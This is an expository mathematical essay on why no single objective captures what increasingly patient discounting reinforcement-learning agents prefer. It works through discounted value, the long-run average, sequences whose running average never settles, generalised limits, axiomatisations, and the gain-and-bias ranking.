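# Why no single objective captures maximising average reward in the limit of discounting

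## What do discounted reward and average reward measure?

Reinforcement learning studies agents that receive a numerical reward for each action and try to collect as much reward as they can. Some of their tasks end, as a game of chess does, while others go on indefinitely, such as directing internet traffic, keeping a warehouse in stock and cooling a data centre (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*).

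In an endless task, an agent receives a reward sequence, an infinite list of numbers r₁, r₂, r₃, ..., one per time step, all between a fixed minimum and maximum. "As much reward as possible" has no clear meaning for such a sequence. Earning 1 at every step and earning 2 at every step both give an infinite total, even though earning 2 is clearly better.

There are two standard ways to score an endless sequence of rewards. Discounting gives a reward less weight the later it comes, so that the sum stays finite. Averaging divides the total reward by the number of steps and takes the limit as the number of steps grows. For a large class of sequences, the discounted score approaches the average as the agent discounts less and less, so the average captures what a perfectly patient agent wants. This doesn't hold in general, and it fails in several separate ways, so the definitions have to be exact.

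### Policies and worlds

A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, after each possible history. For example, a policy could be to take the left road on the first ten visits and the right road on every later visit. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so its action probabilities must be the same on the eleventh visit as on the first.

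The usual model of the world is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action alone determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A simple example has two states and no choices. State A gives a reward of 2 and leads to state B, which gives a reward of 0 and leads back to A. An agent that starts in A receives the reward sequence (2, 0, 2, 0, ...).

Most worlds involve chance, so a policy usually produces a probability distribution over reward sequences rather than a single sequence. The agent compares policies by the expected value of the score it assigns to a sequence.

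### Discounted value

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. The discounted value of a sequence is

(1−γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + ...).

The first reward inside the bracket is not discounted. The factor (1−γ) in front makes the weights sum to 1, so a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1 whatever γ is. At γ = 0.9 the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. Many textbooks leave out (1−γ). This makes no difference to an agent with a fixed γ, because the factor multiplies every score by the same number. Without the factor, however, most scores grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

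Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, distinguish environments that have discounting built in from environments where the designer adds it. Financial tasks have it built in, because a payment next year is worth less than the same payment today. So do tasks where a robot may break down. If the task ends with probability 1−γ after every step, the expected undiscounted total reward up to the breakdown equals the discounted sum. In many other tasks, the designer adds γ only to keep the sum finite. This designer does not want to neglect the future, and so has good reason to push γ towards 1.

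The usual measure of how far ahead a discounting agent looks is the effective horizon, roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is also the expected lifetime of the robot that may break down. This is a rough scale rather than a cut-off, since the first 1/(1−γ) steps hold a little under two thirds of the total weight when γ is close to 1. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, instead counts the steps until half of the weight has gone by. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon as the number of steps that hold all but a fraction ε of the weight, where ε can be chosen freely. All of these horizons grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

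| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Steps that hold half the weight | Steps that hold 99% of the weight | Discounted value of (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1.333 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 | 1.053 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 1.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 1.0005 |

Exponential discounting keeps the horizon at the same length however old the agent is. It also keeps the agent consistent, so the plan that looks best at the start still looks best halfway through. But, as Hutter remarks, for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. His example is that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but nowhere near enough for chess.

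In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between a left loop, which gives a reward of 1 immediately, and a right loop, which gives a reward of 2 after a delay of five steps. Suppose that both loops take five steps, with the 1 on the first step of the left loop and the 2 on the last step of the right loop. The right loop then has the higher discounted value when 2γ⁴ > 1, or γ is above about 0.84. An agent with a lower γ always goes left and averages 0.2 per step, while one with a higher γ always goes right and averages 0.4. So γ can determine which problem the agent is solving, and it is hard to choose a good value without knowing how long rewards take to arrive.

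### The long-run average

The long-run average of a reward sequence is the limit of the mean of its first n rewards as n grows, where that limit exists. It is called the gain in the literature on MDPs. It has no horizon, and it gives the millionth reward the same weight as the first.

Take (2, 0, 2, 0, ...). The mean of the first n rewards is exactly 1 when n is even and 1 + 1/n when n is odd, so the long-run average is 1. For the discounted value only the odd steps count:

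(1−γ) × 2 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + ...) = 2(1−γ)/(1−γ²) = 2/(1+γ).

This is 1.053 at γ = 0.9 and 1.005 at γ = 0.99. It is always above 1, because the 2 comes before the 0 and discounting gives earlier rewards more weight. It exceeds the average by (1−γ)/(1+γ), which shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1.

One step later, the same agent is in state B and its future rewards are (0, 2, 0, 2, ...), with a discounted value of 2γ/(1+γ), or 0.947 at γ = 0.9. Hutter uses the same alternating pattern, with 1 in place of 2, to show that if γ stays fixed as the agent ages, its discounted value of the future alternates between two numbers forever and has no limit, while the average has one. If the starting point is fixed and γ rises towards 1 instead, the gap between the two values closes, and with rewards of 0 and 2 both go to 1.

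The agent spends half its time in each state, and the mean of 2/(1+γ) and 2γ/(1+γ) is 1 for every γ. Naik and colleagues, like Dewanto and Gallagher, point out that this holds in general: weighting each state's discounted value by the long-run share of time the agent spends there gives the average reward, whatever the discount factor. Discounting affects the score only because the score is calculated from one particular state.

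As in the example, the discounted value of any reward stream with a long-run average tends to that average as the discount factor γ approaches 1. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025), a welfare economics paper, states this for streams in which each number is the utility of one generation. The result holds because the discounted value is a weighted average of the means mₙ of the first n rewards, with weight n(1−γ)²γⁿ⁻¹ on mₙ. The first ten means carry about 30 percent of the weight at γ = 0.9 and about half a percent at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the weight shifts to means over ever longer stretches, so if those means settle near some number, the discounted value does too.

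In a finite MDP, the average reward of a stationary policy always exists. Dewanto and Gallagher give the result that the scaled discounted value of any such policy tends to its average reward from every starting state as γ approaches 1. Algorithm designers rely on this. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) replaces an average-reward problem with a discounted problem with a carefully chosen γ, because the best policy for the discounted problem will be nearly the best for the average.

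There is a good case for the average as the goal of an agent that does not discount. Such an agent should weigh all steps equally, and equal weights over n steps give the plain mean. Discounted value also converges to the average as γ approaches 1. Naik and colleagues go further and want researchers to maximise average reward from the outset in tasks without end, treating γ as a setting inside the algorithm, if they use it at all. The weakness in the argument is that the convergence theorem covers only sequences whose average exists, and some bounded sequences have none.

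### Myopic and far-sighted agents

At γ = 0 the discounted value is r₁, so the agent maximises its immediate reward and gives no weight to later ones. This is myopia as defined by discounting. Any γ above 0 makes an agent non-myopic to some degree, but the limit concerns agents with γ close to 1. This family has no agent with γ = 1, because the factor (1−γ) would be zero and the sum it multiplies could be infinite. "The limit of discounting" therefore refers to a trend across increasingly patient agents, and whether there is an agent at the end of that trend is disputed.

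A discount rate of zero can describe either the most short-sighted agent possible or a perfectly patient one, because "discount rate" has two meanings. The forum essay *Open Problems with Myopia*, which asks whether short-sighted AI systems would be safer, applies the term "time-limited myopic" to agents with "a time discount rate of zero", where the rate is the discount factor γ. Naik and colleagues also use "discount rate" for γ. In economics, a discount rate is closer to an interest rate, which Dewanto and Gallagher write as (1−γ)/γ, and a rate of zero means no discounting.

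The essay has an example that fixes the right reading. Pressing a button gives an agent 1 now and costs it 10 in the next round. An agent with γ = 0 presses. If γ is the factor from one round to the next, a single press is worth 1 − 10γ before scaling, so the agent stops pressing once γ passes 0.1. (The essay goes on to argue that an agent with γ = 0 might still refrain for other reasons, for example if it is unsure which round it is in.)

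### What "a single objective" could mean

With γ fixed, the discounted value both ranks reward sequences and puts a number on each of them. These are different achievements.

An ordering of sequences is complete if, for any two sequences u and v, it ranks u above v, v above u, or the two as tied. An incomplete ordering leaves some pairs unranked, which is different from ranking them as tied. Naik and colleagues describe an incomplete ordering of policies. The usual definition counts one policy as better than another only if it does at least as well from every state, so two policies are unranked when each does better from some states and worse from others. This does little harm when the agent can adopt any policy, because in a finite MDP some policy is best from every state. When the agent's design limits it to a smaller set of policies, that set may have no best policy. Scoring each policy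 from a single starting state would make the ordering complete, but Naik and colleagues object that an agent that runs forever may never return to that state.

A real-valued function f represents an ordering if f(u) ≥ f(v) exactly when u is at least as good as v. Any two real numbers are comparable, so only complete orderings can be represented this way, and some complete orderings can't. If outcomes are uncertain, the function's expected values must also rank gambles correctly. Cubing every score keeps the order of sequences but can change the ranking of gambles. An agent that maximises expected score prefers a sure 0.6 to an even chance of 1 or 0, which has an expected score of 0.5. After cubing, it prefers the gamble, because the sure score falls to 0.216 and the gamble's expected score is still 0.5. An objective over sequences, in the full sense, is therefore a function that gives each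 sequence one real number whose expected value the agent maximises.

Someone who says that all very patient agents share a single objective might mean that they all maximise the expected value of the same function, which assigns a number to each reward sequence. The long-run average is the obvious candidate.

They might also mean the weaker claim that the preferences of patient agents converge to a complete ranking of reward sequences, whether or not numbers can represent that ranking.

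Or they might care about policies rather than sequences of rewards, and claim that in a given world one policy is best for every sufficiently patient agent. Researchers call such a policy Blackwell-optimal. The world of the two loops has one, since going right is best for every γ above about 0.84. The claim can hold in a world even if no number or complete ranking covers all conceivable sequences, because a policy only has to beat the alternatives available in that world.

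We should test the number first, then the ranking, then the shared policy, because assigning a number to every sequence would also rank them all.

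## Does every reward sequence have a long-run value?

Some sequences of bounded rewards have no long-run average, because the mean of the first n rewards rises and falls forever without converging. The discounted value of such a sequence also has no limit as γ approaches 1. As an agent becomes more patient, its preference between such a sequence and a steady reward can keep reversing.

### Lower and upper limits

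The running average mₙ is the mean of the first n rewards. Even if it never settles, it has a lower limit and an upper limit. The lower limit is the highest number L such that, for every ε > 0, the running average eventually stays above L − ε. The upper limit is the lowest number U such that, for every ε > 0, it eventually stays below U + ε. The running average has an ordinary limit when these two are equal. In the sequence (2, 0, 2, 0, ...), the rewards have a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 2, but both limits of the running average are 1. The discounted value also has a lower and an upper limit as γ rises to 1.

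For bounded rewards, these limits always come in the same order:

lower limit of the running average ≤ lower limit of the discounted value ≤ upper limit of the discounted value ≤ upper limit of the running average.

Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013) state this chain of inequalities in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, and Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) prove it in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*. The proof relies on the discounted value being a weighted average of the running averages.

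Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the running averages have a lower limit of 0.3, and that they all stay above 0.29 after the first thousand steps. The first thousand averages may be lower, but their share of the weight in the discounted value approaches 0 as γ approaches 1, so the discounted value stays above 0.28 once γ is close enough to 1. The same argument works however small the margin below 0.3, so the lower limit of the discounted value is at least 0.3. Applying the argument to the negated rewards gives the upper half of the chain.

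### When one converges, so does the other

If the running average converges, the two outer numbers in the chain are equal, so the two inner ones must equal them too. This is Frobenius's theorem of 1880.

The converse is harder to prove, because the chain alone allows the discounted value to converge while the running average keeps moving around it. Hardy and Littlewood ruled this out for bounded rewards in 1914. *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control* (Oliu Barton and Vigeral, 2010) combines Hardy and Littlewood's result with the chain in a single theorem, which states that if the two inner numbers are equal, all four are.

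Karamata's 1930 proof shows why. The running average gives equal weight to the first N steps and none to later ones, whereas discounting gives weights that shrink exponentially. If the discounted value tends to some number V as the horizon grows, then agents with horizons such as N, N/2 and N/3 all score close to V when N is large. Any fixed mixture of such agents' weights also gives a score close to V, as long as the shares in the mixture sum to 1 (some can be negative). These mixtures can come as close as we like to equal weights on the first N steps. Since rewards are bounded, a little misplaced weight changes the score only a little, so the running average over N steps must also be close to V.

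The last step fails if rewards can grow without limit in both directions. Take the rewards 1, −2, 3, −4, and so on. The discounted value is (1−γ)/(1+γ)², which tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, but the running average keeps alternating between roughly 1/2 and −1/2.

With bounded rewards, then, the limit of discounting and the long-run average assign values to the same sequences, and the values agree. Both theorems are about one fixed sequence. Oliu Barton and Vigeral give an example in which the equivalence fails when an agent picks the best sequence separately for each horizon.

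### A sequence that never settles

Let the reward be 1 at every step t with 4ᵏ ≤ t < 2·4ᵏ for some k = 0, 1, 2, ..., and 0 at all other steps. Step 1 gives 1, steps 2 and 3 give 0, steps 4 to 7 give 1, steps 8 to 15 give 0, and so on. Each block is twice as long as the one before.

| Last step of the block | Reward in the block | Ones so far | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
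| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 15 | 0 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 31 | 1 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 63 | 0 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 127 | 1 | 85 | 0.669 |
| 255 | 0 | 85 | 0.333 |

After the block of 4ᵏ ones, (4ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/3 of the 2·4ᵏ − 1 steps so far have given a reward of 1, a share that tends to 2/3 as k grows. At the end of each block of zeros, the share is 1/3. The running average therefore has a lower limit of 1/3 and an upper limit of 2/3. It keeps moving between them because each new block is about as long as all the earlier blocks combined, which is long enough to shift the average back.

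Marinacci (1998), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, gives a nearly identical example that starts with two ones and four zeros. He also shows that the average swings more widely when the blocks grow faster. If each block is N times as long as the one before, the average moves between 1/(N+1) and N/(N+1), or between 0.1 and 0.9 when N is 9.

Someone who averages the rewards over the wrong windows can miss this. From step 4ᵏ to step 4ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, the share of ones is 1/3 for every k, so an observer who takes a fresh average over each of these windows may conclude that the sequence has a long-run average. If the windows start at 2·4ᵏ instead, the share is 2/3 every time. *A Characterization of Cesàro Convergence* (2020) shows that a bounded sequence has long-run average ℓ if and only if its averages over the windows from αᵏ to αᵏ⁺¹ tend to ℓ for every α > 1, not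 just for one.

A block of ones from step a to step 2a − 1 contributes γᵃ⁻¹ − γ²ᵃ⁻¹ to the discounted value. At γ = 0.9, the first four blocks of ones contribute 0.100, 0.251, 0.168 and 0.001, and later blocks add almost nothing, so the value is 0.520. At γ = 0.99, it is 0.499. The value is 0.5028 at an effective horizon of 2,933 steps, 0.4973 at 5,867 steps, and 0.5028 again at 11,733 steps.

This pattern repeats forever. If the horizon becomes four times as long, the weights stretch by a factor of four. Each block of ones is also four times as long as the previous block of ones, so the value stays the same, apart from a vanishing effect of the first few steps. If the horizon only doubles, blocks of ones take the place of blocks of zeros, and a value of v becomes roughly 1 − v. In the limit, the discounted value moves between about 0.497 and 0.503. It never converges, as the Hardy–Littlewood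 theorem implies for any bounded sequence without a long-run average.

The discounted value swings far less than the running average because, when γ is close to 1, the exponential weights are always spread over several blocks of ones and zeros, whose effects nearly cancel out. A block from step a to step 2a − 1 never holds more than about a quarter of the total weight.

A swing of about half a percentage point is enough to change an agent's preference. Suppose the agent can have either this block sequence or a steady reward of 0.5. It prefers the block sequence with a horizon of 2,933 steps, the steady reward with 5,867 steps, and the block sequence again with 11,733 steps. However long the horizon, some longer one reverses the preference.

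The swing can also be large. When Bishop and colleagues make the block lengths grow as factorials (1, 2, 6, 24, ...), both the running average and the discounted value swing all the way between 0 and 1, because one block can hold nearly all the weight. In another of their examples, the reward is 0 from step k! until just before step 2·k! for each k, and 1 otherwise. The lower limit is then 1/2 for the running average but 3/4 for the discounted value, because a block of zeros can hold at most a quarter of the discounted weight. Both upper limits are 1. They also show that every pattern of equalities and strict inequalities consistent with the two theorems occurs.

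Bishop and colleagues point out that one state and two actions, with payoffs of 1 and 0, are enough to produce a reward sequence with no long-run average. A policy that depends on the time step can produce any sequence of ones and zeros, including the block sequence. A stationary policy cannot produce that sequence, because in a finite MDP its average reward always exists. A sensible agent in this world would take the payoff of 1 at every step, so the missing average doesn't affect its choice. But the example shows that the long-run average, as it stands, is not defined for every reward sequence.

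Defining a patient agent as one that expects to last a very long time does not give every reward sequence a long-run value. *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2014) studies such agents, who divide their expected total reward by their expected lifetime. The result is the running average if the agent is certain to last exactly n steps, and the discounted value if it has the same chance of breaking down after every step. For the block sequence, as the expected lifetime grows, the running average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, and the discounted value between 0.497 and 0.503. Neither converges, and the range of values depends on the shape of the lifetime distribution.

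### Lower-limit and upper-limit averages

The simplest way to give every bounded reward sequence a finite long-run value is to use the lower limit of its running average, which equals the long-run average where that exists. Marinacci describes this as the standard criterion in economics for agents that do not discount. A more optimistic agent could use the upper limit instead.

An agent can maximise the expected value of either score, so each is a full objective over sequences. But such an agent disagrees with every discounting agent, however patient, about some gambles.

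A fair coin toss decides whether the agent gets the block sequence or its complement, with every 0 and 1 swapped. The running average of the complement is 1 − mₙ, so it also swings between 1/3 and 2/3. Either way, the lower-limit average is 1/3 and the upper-limit average is 2/3, so the expected values of these two averages are also 1/3 and 2/3. Before the toss, however, the expected reward at every step is 1/2. The average of the expected rewards is therefore 1/2, and so is the expected discounted value at every γ.

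An agent that maximises the expected lower-limit average prefers a steady reward of 0.4 to the toss, because it values the toss at only 1/3. A discounting agent prefers the toss, whatever its γ. If the steady reward is 0.6, an agent that maximises the expected upper-limit average prefers the toss, while every discounting agent prefers the steady reward.

Using the lower limit of the discounted value instead reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. The toss then scores about 0.497, so a steady reward of 0.499 beats it, although every discounting agent still values the toss at 0.5. Factorial blocks give the worst case, in which both the sequence and its complement have a lower limit of 0, so the agent prefers a steady reward of 0.01 to the toss.

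One could also take the expectation before the lower limit. Bishop and colleagues define a policy's average cost this way, calculating the expected cost per step over N steps and then taking the upper or lower limit as N grows. The coin toss now scores 1/2, which agrees with the discounting agents. But this score is not the expected value of any function of sequences. The block sequence and its complement each score 1/3 when the agent is sure to get them, while a toss between them scores 1/2. An agent with these preferences would give up some reward to toss a coin between two outcomes it likes equally, which no agent that maximises an expected value would do.

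Both problems arise because lower limits are not additive. The block sequence and its complement sum to a reward of 1 at every step, but the lower limits of their average rewards sum to only 2/3.

### Generalised limits

We can look instead for a score that is additive by definition. A Banach limit assigns a number to every bounded sequence and satisfies four conditions:

- It is linear, so the score of a sum is the sum of the scores, and doubling every reward doubles the score.
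- A sequence without negative rewards never has a negative score.
- A steady reward of 1 has a score of 1.
- Deleting the first reward leaves the score unchanged.

These conditions are enough to determine some scores. The sequences (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) add up to 2 at every step, so their scores sum to 2. Deleting the first reward of one gives the other, so their scores are equal, and each must be 1. The conditions also resolve the problem with the coin toss between the block sequence and its complement. Their scores sum to 1, so the expected score of the toss is 1/2, whatever the score of the block sequence is.

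That score, however, depends on which Banach limit we choose. Marinacci uses results by Lorentz and Sucheston that give the range of possible scores. The smallest score that any Banach limit gives a sequence is the limit, as n grows, of the lowest average reward over n consecutive steps anywhere in the sequence. The largest score is the limit of the highest such averages. The block sequence contains runs of zeros and runs of ones of every length, so its score can be any number from 0 to 1.

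Banach limits can differ from the long-run average even when that average exists. Jonsson and Voorneveld mention a sequence of one 0 and one 1, then two 0s and two 1s, then three 0s and three 1s, and so on. Its blocks grow slowly enough that the running average converges to 1/2. Because the sequence contains arbitrarily long runs of zeros and of ones, some Banach limits assign it 0 and others assign it 1.

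Ultrafilter limits of the running average avoid this. An ultrafilter classifies every set of whole numbers as large or small. A set is large exactly when its complement is small. The overlap of two large sets is large, and so is any set that contains a large set. We also require every finite set to be small. The ultrafilter limit is the number v such that, for any positive margin, the running average is within that margin of v on a large set of steps.

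We can show that such a number always exists by repeatedly halving an interval that contains all the running averages, say from 0 to 1. Either the steps at which the running average is at most 1/2 form a large set, or the remaining steps do. We keep the half of the interval that belongs to the large set, divide it in two and repeat. The intervals shrink to a single number. If the running average converges, this number is the long-run average. Otherwise it lies between the lower and upper limits of the running average.

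For the block sequence, an ultrafilter that labels the set {3, 15, 63, ...} as large gives 1/3, because those are the last steps of the blocks of zeros. One that labels {1, 7, 31, ...} as large gives 2/3. Other ultrafilters give the numbers in between. Nothing in the idea of patience favours one of these sets of steps over another.

Khan and Stinchcombe describe the same kind of score using nonstandard analysis, which extends the number system with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. In that system, one can average the rewards up to an infinitely large step T and round the result to the nearest ordinary number. One can also discount with a γ that is less than 1 by an infinitely small amount, which gives a meaning to the idea of an agent at the limit of increasing patience. But there are many such values of γ, and the corresponding agents give the block sequence different scores,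 between 0.497 and 0.503.

Generalised limits also have the practical drawback that their existence proofs are not constructive. The usual proof, which Khan and Stinchcombe mention, defines the score on the sequences where some chosen set of running averages converges, then extends it to all bounded sequences with the Hahn–Banach theorem. Like the existence proof for suitable ultrafilters, this relies on a form of the axiom of choice, which asserts that a selection exists without giving a way to make it. No designer could write a program that computes such a score for every bounded sequence.

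Even the expected value of an ultrafilter limit may not exist. Suppose that each block is vastly longer than all earlier blocks together, and that a separate fair coin toss for each block decides whether it consists of ones (heads) or zeros (tails). Choose an ultrafilter that labels the set of last steps of blocks as large. At the end of a block, the running average is close to that block's reward, so the ultrafilter limit is 1 if the last steps of the heads blocks form a large set, and 0 otherwise. If the event that the limit is 1 had a probability, it would be one half by symmetry. But changing finitely many tosses never changes the limit, so by Kolmogorov's zero–one law the probability would have to be 0 or 1. The event therefore has no probability, and the limit has no expected value. The expected discounted value of the same gamble is 1/2 at every γ.

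### What the axioms determine

Another way to argue for the average is to start from conditions on preferences and prove that only an agent that maximises the average satisfies them. This works well for sequences that have a long-run average.

Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, begin with periodic sequences, in which a finite pattern of outcomes repeats forever. They impose four axioms:

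- **Ordering:** preferences are complete and transitive.
- **Fairness:** rearranging the outcomes within the pattern makes no difference.
- **Independence:** if two patterns of equal length have the same outcome in the same position, replacing it in both with another outcome does not reverse the preference.
- **Archimedean axiom:** enough repetitions of an advantage, however small, outweigh any fixed disadvantage.

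An agent's preferences over periodic sequences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent maximises average utility. The outcomes do not have to be numbers, since we can derive the utilities from the preferences. We can set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. If the agent is then indifferent between a middling outcome at every step and a repeating pattern with the best outcome in seven steps out of ten and the worst in the other three, the middling outcome has utility 0.7. Li and Wakker do not need to assume that preferences are continuous, which all earlier axiomatisations assumed.

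This is a strong argument for the average. Fairness is close to what it means not to discount, and the other three axioms are familiar from standard theories of choice. Together, the four axioms imply the average without taking a limit of discounting.

To go beyond periodic sequences, Li and Wakker add three axioms. One excludes infinite averages. Another, stability, excludes sequences whose averages do not settle. For example, x and y could be periodic sequences with averages of 0.6 and 0.4. If we repeat the first n outcomes of a stable sequence forever, the result must, from some n onwards, either always be at most as good as x or always be at least as good as y. The block sequence fails this test because its running average keeps rising above 0.6 and falling below 0.4. The axioms therefore leave it out of the domain rather than giving it a value. Any result of this type must exclude it,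 since the axioms are necessary as well as sufficient for maximising an average that exists.

The remaining axiom allows a strict preference between two sequences only if two periodic sequences, one strictly better than the other, fit between them in the long run. An agent that satisfies it therefore can't prefer one of two sequences with the same average, even if that one has an extra reward at the first step. Impossibility theorems address the separate problem of whether a complete ranking could count every such reward without favouring earlier steps.

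Marinacci's axioms cover all bounded sequences, including the block sequence. The agent receives a lottery over prizes at each step. The basic axioms come from Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of choice under ambiguity, which describes agents who are unsure what probabilities to use. Marinacci's agent has a set of possible weightings of time rather than probabilities, and it scores a sequence by its lowest weighted average under any of them.

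Most of these axioms are standard, but intertemporal smoothing builds in caution. If the agent is indifferent between two sequences, it must like a mixture of them at every step at least as much as either one. For example, using the coin toss to mix the block sequence with its complement gives an expected reward of 1/2 at every step, and the agent may strictly prefer this mixture to both sequences. Marinacci notes that the opposite axiom leads to upper limits instead of lower ones. Patience alone does not determine whether the agent should be pessimistic, as under intertemporal smoothing, or optimistic, as under the opposite axiom.

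Marinacci then adds axioms for patience. One makes the weightings indifferent to shifts in time, so that rewards over any finite stretch do not matter. Another treats all steps equally by requiring that rearranging an infinite sequence leave its value unchanged, provided the rearrangement preserves how often each level of reward occurs in the long run. Without this restriction, a reward of 1 on every second step would be worth the same as a reward of 1 on every fourth step, because one sequence can be rearranged into the other. With these axioms and a technical condition, the agent ranks any two sequences that have long-run averages by those averages.

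For sequences without an average, the axioms do not determine the score. If the agent uses the largest set of weightings that the axioms permit, its score is what Marinacci calls the Polya index. This is found by averaging the rewards over the last fraction ε of the first T steps, taking the lower limit as T grows, and then letting ε shrink to zero. The Polya index of the block sequence is 0, because at the end of any long block of zeros, the last tenth of the history is all zeros. The lower-limit average satisfies the same axioms with a smaller set of weightings and gives 1/3. Marinacci could not identify a further axiom that singles out the lower-limit average, although economists usually use it.

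Khan and Stinchcombe arrive at a similarly broad family in their working paper. They consider continuous preferences that are similarly cautious, and require that higher rewards never make a sequence worse. They call preferences patient if changing finitely many rewards makes no difference, and equitable between generations if rearranging rewards makes no difference as long as no reward moves by more than some fixed number of steps. The lower-limit average, the Polya index and the lower limit of the discounted value all satisfy these conditions.

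| Rule | Score of the block sequence |
|---|---|
| Polya index | 0 |
| Lower-limit average | 1/3 |
| Lower limit of the discounted value | about 0.497 |
| Upper limit of the discounted value | about 0.503 |
| Upper-limit average | 2/3 |
| Ultrafilter limit of the running average | between 1/3 and 2/3, depending on the ultrafilter |
| Banach limit | between 0 and 1, depending on the Banach limit |

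All of these rules except some Banach limits agree with the long-run average wherever it exists. The axioms therefore support the average as the objective for sequences that have one, but they allow more than one way to extend it to the rest. Scoring every bounded sequence requires a further assumption, such as caution, or an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter.

How much this matters depends on the agent's world. Khan and Stinchcombe study deterministic worlds in which the agent can get from any state to any other within some fixed number of steps. In these worlds, all the preferences that meet their conditions give the agent's best plan the same score, which is the highest long-run average it can reach. These preferences may still give different scores to plans like the block sequence, but the agent never needs to choose one.

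## Why can no single number record what a nearly undiscounted agent prefers?

A finite gain or loss doesn't change the long-run average. If we add a million to the first reward of (2, 0, 2, 0, ...), the average is still 1. But an agent with γ above 0 values that bonus, however patient it is. So even when the average exists, it doesn't capture everything patient agents care about, and neither can any other single real number.

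### A choice the average cannot settle

Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, gives an example with a single choice. One action gives a reward of 2 immediately, and the other gives a reward of c. After either action, the world alternates forever between two states with rewards of 0 and 2, whatever the agent does. The possible reward sequences are

u = (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...).

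The sequence v is u delayed by one step, with c as compensation for the delay. Both average 1, so an agent that maximises the average is indifferent between them even if c is a million or minus a million.

A discounting agent is not indifferent. Without the factor (1−γ), the discounted sum of u is 2/(1−γ²), and the discounted sum of v is c plus γ times that. The difference is

2(1−γ)/(1−γ²) − c = 2/(1+γ) − c,

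which tends to 1−c as γ approaches 1. If c is below 1, every discounting agent prefers u. If c is above 1, an agent prefers v once γ exceeds 2/c − 1, which is about 0.82 for c = 1.1 and 0.98 for c = 1.01. Very patient agents therefore agree on a price for the delay. It is 1, the average reward for one step. (At c = 1 the difference is still slightly positive for every γ, but it vanishes in the limit.)

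Every discounting agent prefers v to u, but the limits of the scaled discounted values don't show this, because the factor (1−γ) shrinks the difference between the values to zero as γ tends to 1. With c = 3 and γ = 0.999, the scaled values are 1.0005 for u and 1.0025 for v, and both tend to 1.

### Gain and bias

To see what the average leaves out, suppose that a reward sequence has long-run average g, and write each reward as rₜ = g + dₜ. The unscaled discounted sum then splits into two parts:

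g/(1−γ) + (d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + ...).

Let Dₜ = d₁ + ... + dₜ be the surplus over the average that the agent has accumulated by step t. Each dₜ is the difference between Dₜ and Dₜ₋₁, so we can rewrite the second part as

(1−γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + ...).

This is the scaled discounted value of the sequence D₁, D₂, D₃, .... By Frobenius's theorem, it tends to the long-run average of that sequence, if there is one. This average is the bias, h, and the average reward g is the gain. Therefore

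discounted sum = g/(1−γ) + h + a remainder that tends to 0.

For u, the accumulated surplus is 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., so the bias is 1/2. For v, it is c−1, c, c−1, c, ..., so the bias is c − 1/2. The biases differ by 1−c, as before.

| Reward sequence | Gain | Bias | Gain/(1−γ) + bias at γ = 0.99 | Discounted sum at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) | 1 | 0.5 | 100.5 | 100.503 |
| (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) | 1 | −0.5 | 99.5 | 99.497 |
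| (1, 1, 1, ...) | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| (3, 0.5, 0.5, ...) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| (1, 0, 0, ...) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dewanto and Gallagher trace this expansion to a 1962 paper by the statistician David Blackwell. They also give the full series. Its later terms vanish as γ approaches 1 and matter only if policies tie on both gain and bias. Jonsson notes that every stationary policy in a finite MDP has a gain and a bias, because its expected rewards are the sum of a periodic sequence and a sequence with a finite total.

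We can now work out what the limit-discounted comparison does. It ranks u at least as high as v if the lower limit of the discounted sum of u−v, as γ approaches 1, is at least zero. By the expansion, this sum is

(g_u − g_v)/(1−γ) + (h_u − h_v) + a remainder that tends to 0.

If u has the higher gain, the first term grows without limit and the agent prefers u, whatever the biases are. If the gains are equal, the first term is zero for every γ, so the preference depends on the biases. The comparison therefore ranks sequences by gain first and uses bias only to break ties. This ranking is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

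No discounting agent has exactly these preferences. Compare a steady reward of 0.501 with the sequence (50.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...), which has a lower gain but a bias of 50. The limit-discounted comparison favours the steady reward. A discounting agent agrees only if 0.001/(1−γ) is more than 50, which requires an effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), of more than 50,000 steps. A smaller difference in gain would require a longer horizon. A high enough γ therefore exists for each pair with different gains, but no single γ works for all of them.

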